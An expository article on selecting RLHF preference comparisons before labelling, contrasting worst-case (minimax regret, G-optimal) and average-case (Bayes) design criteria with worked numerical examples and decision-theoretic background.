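# Worst-case and average-case criteria for choosing human feedback data in advance

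## What is being chosen, and what do "worst case" and "average case" mean here?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements of their output. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and label the better one. Developers use these labels to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Human labels cost much more than generated text, so developers usually have many more pairs of responses than they can afford to have labelled. They have to choose which pairs to send to annotators, and often have to choose all of them before the first label comes back.

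Under a worst-case criterion, a good choice of feedback data limits the loss for the least favourable human preferences that the designer considers possible. Under an average-case criterion, a good choice performs well on average over likely preferences and typical prompts. The two criteria can favour quite different data. Both terms are ambiguous unless we specify what the maximum or average is taken over.

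### How comparisons train a reward model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the pipeline in three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimise the language model against that reward model. The choice of which responses to compare belongs to the second step and tends to get little attention. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, report that teams typically sample several responses per prompt from the initial model, pick two at random and send the pair to labellers. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, propose generating a larger pool of responses and using the same labelling budget on only the most informative pairs.

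To get from preferences to scores, one needs an assumption about how annotators choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal reward split the annotators evenly. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response 73% of the votes, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Training then fits the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable, by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the dataset. This formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as Lambert points out.

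Most theory about choosing pairs assumes a linear reward. Each response, together with its prompt, is described by a list of numbers called its features, and the reward is the inner product of those features with an unknown vector θ, the reward parameter. The features usually come from inside a language model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list feature dimensions from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. The difference vector b is the features of one response minus those of another response to the same prompt, so the difference between their rewards is θᵀb. Fitting the reward model then becomes a logistic regression on difference vectors, and the comparisons give information about θ only along directions that some difference vector covers.

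The linear theory simplifies training because it keeps the features fixed and fits only the last layer. Developers normally train the whole network, as Liu and colleagues describe, so the features change too. The theory also needs a limit on the size of θ, because otherwise the loss could be arbitrarily large in a direction without any labels. The set of reward parameters that a designer considers possible is called the parameter class, Θ. Scheid and colleagues include every θ of length at most one, and they assume that features also have length at most one.

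### Why choose all the pairs at once?

Developers choose comparisons in advance mainly because of how they buy labels. Lambert describes contracts with data vendors in which developers must book a slot weeks ahead for high-demand subjects such as mathematics and coding. The data then arrives in weekly batches, over about six weeks in one example contract worth roughly $500,000. Han and colleagues argue that coordinating human labelling is costly and that selecting the comparisons in advance is easier. Scheid and colleagues call it impractical to wait for each label before choosing the next pair.

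The same argument appears outside work on language models. In *Design of Experiments for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, Zanette, Dong and colleagues (2021) start from text-message programmes that help parents with their children's reading. They argue that a fixed plan for collecting data is useful when several people gather data at the same time and cannot easily communicate, or when every change of plan requires new engineering work or staff training. Such a plan, made before anyone has seen a label, is an offline design.

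Adaptive methods use earlier labels to choose new pairs, which may work better than choosing a single batch in advance when feedback comes quickly. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases such a method on the intuition that near-ties are the most informative pairs to query, though finding them requires some estimate of the rewards. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large pipeline of human and AI labels that runs in rounds and prioritizes data similar to cases where the current reward model is wrong or has low confidence.

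A middle way is to send out a batch, wait for all its labels, then choose the next batch. Scheid and colleagues consider this more realistic than feedback after every label. It is less clear how much smaller batches help. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) found generally more stable results with small annotation batches, but no clear trend for some selection methods. Even an adaptive pipeline has to choose its first batch without any labels.

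AI-generated labels are cheaper and faster to get than human labels. According to Lambert, synthetic preference data performs comparably to human data in academic work, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Choosing pairs is a different problem from learning from an existing log of comparisons, although both are called "offline". With a log, the pairs are fixed and the learner can only decide how to use the labels. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies this case with a linear reward. It shows that, for any number of comparisons, there are cases in which relying on the maximum likelihood estimate alone gives an expected loss of at least 0.1. Under the same assumptions about coverage, the loss shrinks roughly like √(d/n) for a pessimistic rule, which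 lowers its reward estimates for responses that the log covers poorly. Here d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. Someone who chooses the pairs can improve the coverage itself, and so has less need for pessimism afterwards.

### What a design measures

A design π gives each pair b in the pool a share π(b) of the labelling budget, and the shares add up to one. With n labels in total, pair b gets about nπ(b) of them. Scheid and colleagues round these numbers to whole numbers and repeat each pair that many times, while Han and colleagues draw n pairs at random according to the shares. Annotators can label the same pair more than once, which makes sense because their answers are noisy.

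How much does one label reveal? Under the Bradley-Terry model, as Liu and colleagues set out, a label on a pair with difference vector b contributes the information

σ(θᵀb) · (1 − σ(θᵀb)) · b bᵀ

The product of the two σ terms is largest at a tie, where it equals 1/4, and it falls towards zero when nearly all annotators would agree. It also depends on θ, which nobody knows in advance. An offline design can get around this by leaving the product out and keeping only the part that depends on the features. Summing over the pool gives the information matrix:

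V(π) = Σ π(b) b bᵀ

The variance factor for a direction b is bᵀ V(π)⁻¹ b. It is proportional to the variance of the estimated reward difference along b, so a smaller value means a more accurate estimate. When rewards are close together, the variance is about 4/n times the variance factor.

A small example makes this concrete. A pool has 100 prompts with two responses each. For 90 of the prompts the difference vector is (1,0), so the two responses differ only in the first feature. For the other 10 it is (0,1). If a share p of the budget goes to the common direction, V(π) is a diagonal matrix with entries p and 1 − p, and the variance factors are 1/p and 1/(1 − p). Here are three ways to split the budget:

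| Split (common/rare) | Variance factor for (1,0) | Variance factor for (0,1) | Average over the 100 prompts | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 1.11 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 75/25 | 1.33 | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 50/50 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Labelling every prompt the same number of times produces the 90/10 split. A 75/25 split has a lower average variance factor and a lower maximum. Moving from 90/10 to 50/50 leaves the average unchanged and cuts the maximum from 10 to 2, but raises the variance factor for common prompts from 1.11 to 2. A G-optimal design minimises the maximum. Average-case designs minimise the trace criterion, and the average used here is a simple case of it.

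The imbalance can be much worse than this. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) describes a pool of L prompts in which only one prompt carries any information about a certain feature. Uniform sampling uses about one label in L on that feature, and the bound on the largest error grows in proportion to L. With a well-chosen design, the paper's bound depends on the number of features and not on the size of the pool.

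### Simple regret and the plug-in rule

Accurate estimates are only a means. What matters in the end is the quality of the responses that the reward model favours. Suppose, then, that after labelling one computes an estimate of θ and chooses, for each prompt, the response with the highest estimated reward. This is the plug-in rule. The simple regret on a prompt x is the true reward lost by that choice:

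regret_x(θ) = max_a θᵀa − θᵀâ_x

Here a ranges over the feature vectors of the responses to x, and â_x is the feature vector of the chosen response. Actual RLHF only shifts probability towards high-scoring responses, and it penalises moving too far from the initial model. Han and colleagues measure the loss in that penalised objective, but the plug-in rule is easier to analyse and captures the main risk, which is ranking a worse response first.

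Much of the research on bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown rewards) uses cumulative regret, which adds up the reward lost at every step. This suits a website that has to serve real users while it gathers data, but not labelling. Scheid and colleagues observe that nobody is worse off when an annotator compares two terrible responses. *Pure Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits Problems* similarly treats simple regret as the appropriate measure when each trial consumes resources rather than reward. *Experiment Planning with Function Approximation* (2024) also uses simple regret to judge sampling plans that stay the same throughout data collection.

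The distinction affects which pairs to compare. Cumulative regret gives a reason to keep comparing responses that already seem good. But two excellent responses with nearly the same features have a difference vector close to zero, so a label on that pair provides almost no information about θ. Comparing one of them with a mediocre response from another part of the feature space can provide far more.

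Another possible criterion is the probability of finding the single best response. Scheid and colleagues decided against it because the gap between the best response and the runner-up can be arbitrarily small. Choosing a runner-up that is almost as good would count as a complete failure under this criterion, even though the simple regret would be close to zero.

### Where to take a maximum and where an average

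Simple regret depends on the true reward parameter, the prompt, and the random noise in the labels. For each, a designer has to decide whether to consider the worst case or the average.

Start with the reward parameter. Write R(θ) for the regret over the whole set of prompts, however one combines them, and E for the average over the randomness of the labels. Then

Maximal regret of π = max over θ in Θ of E[R(θ)]

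Bayes regret of π = ∫ E[R(θ)] p(θ) dθ

where p is a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each reward parameter is before any labels arrive. In the maximal regret, the maximum stands outside the average over labels. The least favourable θ may therefore depend on the design, but not on the luck of the annotation. An average never exceeds a maximum, so a bound on the maximal regret also bounds the Bayes regret for every prior on Θ. The reverse does not hold.

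For prompts, the options are

R(θ) = max_x regret_x(θ) or R(θ) = Σ_x w_x regret_x(θ)

where w_x is the frequency of prompt x. Zanette and colleagues use the average and acknowledge that it is the looser requirement. They explain that the largest error over all contexts (their word for what are prompts here) may be hard to bring down if some directions in feature space rarely become available. This is a real obstacle in their setting, where contexts arrive at random during the experiment. It is much less of one with a pool. The designer in the example can send the ten rare prompts to annotators as often as the budget permits, and the 50/50 split does just that.

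Taking the literal maximum over labels would be useless, because under the Bradley-Terry model every sequence of labels has some probability, including the one in which every annotator picks the worse response. Researchers therefore either average over the labels or prove a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ. Scheid and colleagues do both. In their setting, a high-probability bound easily gives a bound on the average, because the regret can never exceed 2 when θ and the features have length at most one, so the cases where the high-probability bound fails add at most 2δ to the average.

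Many methods are worst-case in one of these places and average-case in another. Scheid and colleagues take the maximum over prompts and want a guarantee for every θ in the unit ball. Zanette and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues in their work on existing logs, also want a guarantee that does not depend on a prior over θ, but they average over contexts. Mukherjee and colleagues minimise the largest prediction error over prompts and mention the average as an alternative for later work. Han and colleagues average over prompts throughout. Their lower bound on the loss also averages over a prior on θ and over the labels, while their upper bound holds with high probability at the true θ.

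The running example, with 1,000 labels, shows how much these decisions matter. To keep the arithmetic short, it allows only two reward parameters, (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), so either the common direction or the rare one matters a little and the other doesn't matter at all. It also treats the estimates as normally distributed. Under the 90/10 split, the estimated difference along the rare direction has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the true difference is also 0.2, the plug-in rule picks the worse response about 16% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.032 on each rare prompt. The table gives the regret in thousandths. For the Bayes regret, the prior puts 99% on (0.2, 0) and 1% on (0, 0.2).

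| Reward parameters | Prompts | 90/10 | 75/25 | 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Maximum | 31.7 | 11.4 | 2.5 |
| Maximum | Average | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Average (99/1 prior) | Maximum | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Average (99/1 prior) | Average | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

With a maximum over both reward parameters and prompts, the 50/50 split is by far the best of the three. With a maximum over reward parameters and an average over prompts, 75/25 is best, because the rare prompts now make up only a tenth of the total. With the lopsided prior, 90/10 is best whether one takes the maximum or the average over prompts. This last result depends entirely on the prior. If both parameters are equally likely and one averages over prompts, the regrets are 1.7, 0.8 and 1.3, and 75/25 is best again.

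## Why guard against every reward parameter instead of averaging over them?

In the running example, the best split depended on the prior. With a worst-case criterion, there is no need to choose a prior. There are four main reasons to prefer this criterion, though two of them count more against averaging over responses or prompts than against averaging over reward parameters.

### Where would a prior come from?

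Scheid and colleagues argue that it is hard to hypothesize about the reward parameter when the features are language model embeddings. A single coordinate has no agreed meaning, so nobody can say in advance that annotators will care more about the 412th coordinate than the 413th. Scheid and colleagues therefore guard against every parameter in the unit ball, and they make no assumption about how the pool of responses was produced.

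The best reply is that developers have usually trained reward models before, and if the embedding stays the same, the last-layer weights of those models are a sample of plausible reward parameters. Min and Russo (2023) similarly note in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* that companies that run thousands of A/B tests, in which different users see different versions of a product, can use past tests to help calibrate a prior for the next one. The analogy is weaker when a developer moves to a new base model, because the new coordinates don't correspond to the old ones. It is also weaker when annotators get new guidelines, because older reward models contain no information about what the guidelines added.

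But the unit ball is an assumption too. Suppose someone rescales the second feature in the running example, so that the difference vector for rare prompts becomes (0,10) instead of (0,1). The responses haven't changed, but a parameter of length one now allows a reward difference of up to 10 on rare prompts and only 1 on common ones, so the choice of units has changed the worst case. A designer who does without a prior still has to decide how large a reward difference is conceivable in each direction. If nobody decides this deliberately, it depends on how the embedding happens to be scaled.

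### One set of pairs for several objectives

Another reason is that the developer may not yet know what the data will be for. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that learns from human comparisons of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The algorithm selects all the comparisons before anyone labels them. At each step it finds the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier choices cover poorly, and adds that difference to the information matrix. It then runs each pair of policies to produce two trajectories. Annotators label the trajectory pairs, and the algorithm fits the reward and computes a policy.

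Since the selection uses no information about the reward, the same trajectories can be used to learn any reward that is linear in the features. If we ignore logarithmic terms and a few constants, the number of labels needed to get within ε of the best policy grows like κ²d²/ε². This label count doesn't depend on how many states or actions there are, which matters when labels cost more than trajectories. However, the factor κ can grow exponentially with the largest total reward of a trajectory. Zhan and colleagues call this a drawback and show that comparing single actions instead of whole trajectories can reduce it.

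For a language model, annotators could judge the same pairs once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The developer would reuse the pairs but pay for new labels. The labels can also be reused when the reward stays the same and only the mix of prompts changes. Suppose the true parameter in the running example is (0, 0.2), and rare prompts later grow from a tenth of the traffic to half of it. With 1,000 labels, the average regret is then 0.016 under the 90/10 split and 0.0013 under the 50/50 split.

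A developer who can list the later objectives has less need for this protection. With three candidate rewards, the developer can average or take the maximum over those three and ignore the rest of the unit ball. Guarding against every θ is most useful for objectives that nobody has thought of yet, and it helps only if the features capture what those objectives depend on.

### The largest error matters more than the average error

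Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 responses whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. It scores 999 of them exactly right and overrates the other, whose true reward is 0, by 5. The average error is only 0.005, but the plug-in rule picks the overrated response. If the best response has a reward of 1, the regret is also 1.

The harm depends on how hard the system optimises, even when the reward model's accuracy stays the same. If the system draws 10 of the 1,000 responses at random and returns the one with the highest score, it returns the overrated response 1% of the time. This rises to 10% with 100 draws and 100% with all 1,000.

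A bound on the largest error does limit the regret. Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the estimate, a* for the best response and â for the response with the highest estimate. Then

r(a*) − r(â) = [r(a*) − r̂(a*)] + [r̂(a*) − r̂(â)] + [r̂(â) − r(â)]

The middle term cannot be positive, because â has the highest estimate. The other two terms are each at most the largest error, so the regret is at most twice that error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) likewise bounds the regret of a plug-in rule by the largest estimation error over the available actions. A small average error gives no comparable guarantee unless we also know how many responses the average covers.

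The same thing can happen with a linear reward and honest labels. Zhu and colleagues show that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true parameter when errors in each direction are weighted by how well the data cover it. Their example of a persistent loss of 0.1 needs only four possible responses. In the running example, such a failure can arise if the rare direction gets only one label out of 1,000. If the true parameter is (0, 0.2), the annotator prefers the worse response with probability 45%. When that happens, the fit puts the second coordinate near the edge of the unit ball with the wrong sign, and the plug-in rule gets all ten rare prompts wrong. More labels for the common pairs would not help. The weighted error would still be small, because the rare direction has a weight of only one in a thousand.

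Pessimism can also deal with such errors after the labels have arrived, as it does in the example of Zhu and colleagues. They add that the usual penalty for moving away from the initial language model may work similarly, since it keeps the model near responses that the data cover. However, pessimism cannot replace missing comparisons. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) gives an example with three actions, in which most labels compare the first with the second, few compare the second with the third, and none compare the third with the first. The third action is the best, but maximum likelihood picks the second with high probability. The pessimistic version still ranks the second action first, because it more heavily penalises actions that the data cover less.

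The example of the 1,000 responses is a strong argument against judging a design by its average error, but a weaker one against averaging over reward parameters. Bayes regret already includes the optimisation step, so a Bayesian can accept the example and still average regret over a prior.

### Averages can neglect rare prompts

The best experimental evidence on this point comes from training environments and involves no human labels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn to pursue a proxy goal because it nearly always coincides with the intended one during training. In one of their environments, a mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner during training, so a mouse that learns to run to that corner does well there but badly when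 the cheese is somewhere else.

Training for average performance can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and the wrong one require different behavior in a share α of the mazes. A policy that is optimal in all the other mazes loses at most α on average, so training that stops within ε of the optimum can end with the wrong goal whenever α is at most ε. By contrast, a policy within ε of the smallest possible maximal regret loses at most ε on every distribution of mazes.

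Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid-world environments, varying the share of revealing mazes from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and then tested them on revealing mazes. Standard training on randomly drawn mazes kept producing agents with the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two environments and about 1% in the third. The regret-based methods kept a collection of mazes on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of the best achievable reward and trained on those more often. In the environment with cheese in the corner, all of these methods worked at a share of 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The most flexible method, when given exact values for the best achievable reward, worked in all three environments at every positive share tested.

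The results were less consistent when the values were estimated. In the most complex environment, where the mouse has to collect keys and open chests, the same flexible method did worse than standard training because its regret estimates were biased. High rewards in the revealing mazes were hard to reach by chance, so the method underestimated how much reward the agent was missing.

Two differences limit what these theorems imply for labelling. The agent in the theorems sees which maze it is in, so a perfect policy has zero regret in every maze. A designer of feedback data never sees θ, and with finitely many noisy labels the smallest possible maximal regret is normally above zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume a reliable reward signal in the rare mazes, whereas in RLHF the designer has to spend the labelling budget to get a reliable signal on rare prompts.

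An average that gave rare cases more weight could also have worked, since standard training succeeded once the revealing mazes made up a tenth of the total. Setting those weights requires knowing which mazes are revealing, and in the maze experiments the algorithm isn't given this information. It is easier with a pool of prompts, because the difference vectors show which directions are rare before anyone labels anything, so the designer can raise their weight. But a rare direction may also be unimportant to users, and labels used on it leave fewer for prompts that matter.

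### Wald's rule and Savage's

The choice between a maximum and an average is much older than RLHF. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) describes a statistician who must decide knowing only that the true distribution belongs to some class. The parameter class Θ plays the same role here. Wald considers solutions that minimise an average risk, which he calls Bayes solutions, and solutions that minimise the maximum risk. He interprets the problem as a zero-sum game between two players. He also treats the choice of experiment as part of the decision, and defends making many observations in a single stage when each one takes a long time, as in agriculture.

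The worst-case choice depends heavily on how loss is defined. If loss is simply negative reward, minimising the maximum loss means maximising the lowest reward. This is the maximin rule, and it gives a strange answer in the running example. Suppose the better response in each pair earns 0.2 when its direction matters, and all other rewards are zero. If θ is (0, 0.2), even perfect choices earn only 0.02 on average over the prompts, because only ten prompts matter. If θ is (0.2, 0), tossing a coin on every common prompt already earns 0.09. The lowest reward therefore always occurs at (0, 0.2), and the maximin rule assigns all 1,000 labels to the rare pairs. Its regret at (0.2, 0) is 0.09, about 80 times the maximal regret of the 75/25 split.

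Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe a central objection to maximin, which is that it concentrates on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example, in which the class includes a case where all rewards are zero. The worst case is then the same whatever the agent does, so maximin gives no guidance. Regret avoids this problem because it measures how much more the agent could have gained, which is zero for every choice when all rewards are zero.

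Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace minimax regret to Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) distinguishes loss from negative income and discusses confusion between the two among the objections to minimax rules. Yet the same book became a standard defence of averaging. It sets out postulates for preferences between acts with uncertain consequences, and shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy them all acts as if averaging utility over a personal probability distribution. One postulate, the sure-thing principle, requires that if you would prefer one design to another whether or not some event occurs, you prefer it before you know if the event occurs.

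Savage had hoped to justify the popular statistical methods of the day, including minimax rules, from this starting point. He devoted a chapter to interpreting the minimax rule as a rule for groups. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he admits that he found no such justification and lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices.

Savage's argument is strongest when the person designing the feedback data has a belief to average over. His postulates require coherent preferences, but they don't supply a prior for a 4,096-dimensional embedding. A designer who invents a prior to satisfy them may be coherent and still badly wrong. But declining to state a prior doesn't remove the uncertainty, and it can hide assumptions such as the scaling of the unit ball.

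### An option nobody chooses can reverse the ranking

Minimax regret also has a flaw, which arises because it compares each option with the best one available. Suppose the reward parameter is either (1,0) or (0,1), and we have to choose a response without any labels.

| Response | Features | Reward if θ = (1,0) | Reward if θ = (0,1) | Maximal regret, A and B only | Maximal regret with C added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
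| A | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |

When A and B are the only options, A has the lower maximal regret. Adding C makes B the best choice, even though C is not chosen and adding it gives no information about θ. The choice changes because C raises the best available reward in the first column, which pushes A's maximal regret above B's.

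This violates Chernoff's condition, also known as Sen's α, which says that the best option in a large set should remain the best after we remove some of the others. *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a university problem set, introduces it as a principle that some decision theorists defend. Savage's chapter on objections to the minimax rule includes a section on the rule's failure to "generate a simple ordering". Averaging doesn't have this problem. If both parameters are equally likely, A earns 0.5 on average and B earns 0.45, with or without C.

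Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight properties that a criterion should have and finds that none of the common criteria has them all. An iterated form of minimax regret has all eight, but only under certain conditions on the decision problem, and Nordbrock gives examples to show that the result can fail without them.

For feedback data, the objection applies to adding responses, not designs. Regret is measured against the best response to a prompt, so adding a response to the pool can change the designs' maximal regrets, but adding a fourth split to the running example leaves those of the other three unchanged. This dependence on the pool is awkward when the pool consists of random samples from a language model, because one more sample could change which design looks best. It also makes some sense, since failing to choose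 a better response is a real loss to the user.

### What the minimax theorem settles

The two criteria are more closely related than the dispute suggests. Call a design together with a rule for choosing responses a strategy, and allow strategies that involve a coin toss. The best Bayes regret under any prior is at most the best maximal regret. The minimax theorem gives conditions under which some prior closes the gap:

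min over strategies of maximal regret = max over priors of (min over strategies of Bayes regret)

A prior that attains the maximum on the right is called least favourable. No other prior is worse for a designer who knows it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the equality for a finite set of environments with finitely many states and actions and a fixed horizon. They leave it open for uncountable families of priors. Wald needed the theorem for games with infinitely many strategies and spent a chapter of his book extending it.

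The running example illustrates the theorem. Suppose each of the two parameters can also occur with its sign reversed, and both signs are equally likely. By symmetry, the regrets don't change. The plug-in rule is now the best way to use the labels, because the prior doesn't favour either response. With 1,000 labels and regret averaged over prompts, the split with the lowest maximal regret is about 69/31. Its regret is 0.78 thousandths whether the common or the rare direction matters. The least favourable prior puts about 52% on the common direction and 48% on the rare one, and a Bayesian with this prior would also choose 69/31.

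A worst-case designer can answer the charge of incoherence, at least for a single decision, by naming a prior that leads to the same choice. But this prior need not be anyone's belief. It depends on the pool, the loss and the number of labels, so it can change even when nothing about the annotators does. With 100 labels instead of 1,000, regret is larger when the common direction matters than when it doesn't, however the budget is split. The least favourable prior then puts all its weight on the common direction, and the worst-case design sends every label there.

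Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a strategy can be optimal for the least favourable prior without minimising the maximal regret, so knowing this prior may not be enough to find the worst-case strategy. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 0.2, but we have no labels and don't know which is better. If each is equally likely to be better, always choosing the first response has a Bayes regret of 0.1, and so does tossing a coin. But always choosing the first has a maximal regret of 0.2, while the coin toss has an expected regret of 0.1 whichever response is better.

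Their experiments suggest that planning for the worst prior can help when the assumed prior is wrong. In small decision problems with 16 possible environments, the minimax policy had clearly lower worst-case regret than a policy optimised for a uniform prior. In larger problems, with five states, two actions and a horizon of 1,000 steps, an approximate minimax policy was the most robust over six priors. In bandit problems with two options, the worst priors they found made the options as hard to tell apart as possible. The worst case for comparisons similarly involves options that are nearly tied.

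The theorem does not determine how much average performance a designer should give up for protection. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention an early compromise by Hodges and Lehmann (1952), which limits the maximal risk and uses a prior to choose within that limit. The table applies this idea to the running example, with a prior of 99% on the common direction and a cap of 1.5 on the maximal regret. All regrets are in thousandths and averaged over prompts.

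| Criterion | Best split | Regret if the common direction matters | Regret if the rare direction matters | Bayes regret under the 99/1 prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest Bayes regret | 98/2 | 0.16 | 6.5 | 0.22 |
| Lowest Bayes regret with a cap | 79/21 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| Lowest maximal regret | 69/31 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

If the 99/1 prior is right, the full worst-case design adds 0.56 thousandths to Bayes regret. If the rare direction is the one that matters, the design reduces regret by 5.7 thousandths. The capped design achieves most of that reduction while adding less than half as much Bayes regret as the full design.

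## How does worst-case regret become a design problem?

The worst-case splits in the last tables came from comparing regret at two given reward parameters. Nobody can compare regret one parameter at a time across a whole ball of parameters in thousands of dimensions. The usual solution is to minimise the largest variance factor instead of the largest regret, because the variance factor depends only on the design and the features. With two responses per prompt and Gaussian noise, both criteria give the same design. With more responses, the argument relies on an upper bound.

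### Two responses per prompt

Suppose that annotators give numbers instead of votes. For a pair with difference vector b, the annotator reports the true reward difference θᵀb plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. After T labels (the number written n in earlier formulas), the designer estimates θ by least squares. The estimated reward difference then follows a normal distribution around the true one, with standard deviation

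s = σ √(bᵀ V(π)⁻¹ b / T)

This formula contains neither θ nor the labels, so we can optimise the accuracy of the estimate before taking any measurement (Sadeghi, Linder and colleagues, 2018, *Lecture 7*).

Let Δ be the true reward gap between the two responses. The plug-in rule chooses the worse response when the estimated difference has the wrong sign. This happens with probability Φ(−Δ/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Each such mistake costs Δ, so

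expected regret = Δ Φ(−Δ/s)

A larger gap makes the mistake more expensive but also less likely:

| True gap Δ | Chance of choosing the worse response | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 46% | 0.046 s |
| 0.5 s | 31% | 0.154 s |
| 0.75 s | 23% | 0.170 s |
| 1 s | 16% | 0.159 s |
| 2 s | 2.3% | 0.046 s |
| 3 s | 0.13% | 0.004 s |

Setting the derivative to zero gives a maximum expected regret of about 0.17 s, at Δ ≈ 0.75 s. The maximal regret on a prompt is therefore about 0.17 σ/√T times the square root of its variance factor. The design that minimizes the largest of these regrets over all prompts is the one that minimizes the largest variance factor, which is the G-optimal design. We take both maxima, over θ and over prompts, outside the average over labels. The match with G-optimality depends on taking the maximum over prompts. If we averaged over prompts but still took the maximum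 over θ, the best split in the running example would be about 81/19 instead of 50/50.

With σ = 1 and T = 100, the rare direction determines the maximal regret of the 90/10 and 75/25 splits, and both directions are equally bad under 50/50:

| Split (common/rare) | Largest s | Least favourable gap | Maximal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.316 | 0.24 | 0.054 |
| 75/25 | 0.200 | 0.15 | 0.034 |
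| 50/50 | 0.141 | 0.11 | 0.024 |

### The worst reward parameter is a near-tie

The least favourable parameter for a worst-case criterion makes two responses nearly tied, with a reward gap just at the edge of what the data can detect. A strong but outlandish preference, such as annotators loving gibberish, is easier to detect because even a few labels show which response is better when the rewards differ enormously.

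The earlier tables fixed the gap at 0.2, which is close to the worst case for the 90/10 split with 1,000 comparisons but an easy case for the 50/50 split. At that gap, regret on rare prompts was about 12 times as large under the 90/10 split as under the 50/50 split. If we instead evaluate each split at its own least favourable gap, the ratio is only √5, or about 2.2.

The worst-case gap shrinks like 1/√T as the number of labels, T, grows. Scheid and colleagues use parameters that shrink at the same rate to show that no method can do much better than theirs. They set every coordinate of θ to either √(d/T) or −√(d/T), so the correct signs become harder to detect as T grows. A fixed, smooth prior puts less and less probability on such small gaps, which is why the average regret can fall as fast as 1/T.

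Near-ties also weaken the objection about the scaling of the unit ball. Multiplying the second feature by 10, as before, leaves the variance factor for rare prompts at 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of labels on common prompts. The G-optimal design is still 50/50, and its maximal regret doesn't change as long as the parameter class contains the near-ties. In the original example with σ = 1, the edge of the unit ball would affect the 90/10 split only if there were fewer than six labels.

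In high dimensions, the edge can matter up to much larger label budgets. Suppose d = 4,096, a pair has a variance factor of 4,096, and its difference vector has length 0.5. No θ in the unit ball can produce a gap larger than 0.5. The least favourable gap stays above this limit until about 9,300 labels. With smaller budgets, 0.17 s overstates the maximal regret on such pairs, and the G-optimal design may protect them more than necessary.

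### A bound for more than two responses

When a prompt has more than two responses, several near-ties can occur at once. Suppose a prompt has four responses at the corners of a square, with features (±½, ±½). The plug-in rule in effect chooses the sign of each coordinate separately. Suppose also that the labels are split evenly between the two pairs of opposite corners, with σ = 1 and T = 100 as before. Each coordinate's estimate then has a standard deviation of 0.1 and adds at most 0.017 to the regret, so the total can reach 0.034. Applying the two-response formula to the pair with the largest variance factor would give only 0.024.

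A more general argument starts like the earlier bound by the largest error, with the best response a* to some prompt and the plug-in choice â. The estimated difference θ̂ᵀ(a* − â) cannot be positive, so subtracting it from the regret gives an upper bound:

regret ≤ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ(a* − â)

The vector a* − â is one of the difference vectors b for this prompt. Now insert V^(1/2) V^(−1/2), which is the identity matrix, between the error and b. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so

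(θ − θ̂)ᵀb ≤ √((θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂)) · √(bᵀ V⁻¹ b)

We don't know in advance which pair the plug-in rule will confuse, so we replace the last term by its largest value over the pool:

regret ≤ estimation error × largest √(variance factor)

The estimation error in this formula weights each direction by how well the design covers it. With least squares, its expected square is σ² trace(V V⁻¹)/T = σ²d/T for any design with invertible V. The design therefore affects the bound only through the largest variance factor, so a G-optimal design minimises the bound. Scheid and colleagues use the same steps for pairwise votes, with a small regularisation term in the matrix and a longer argument to control the estimation error.

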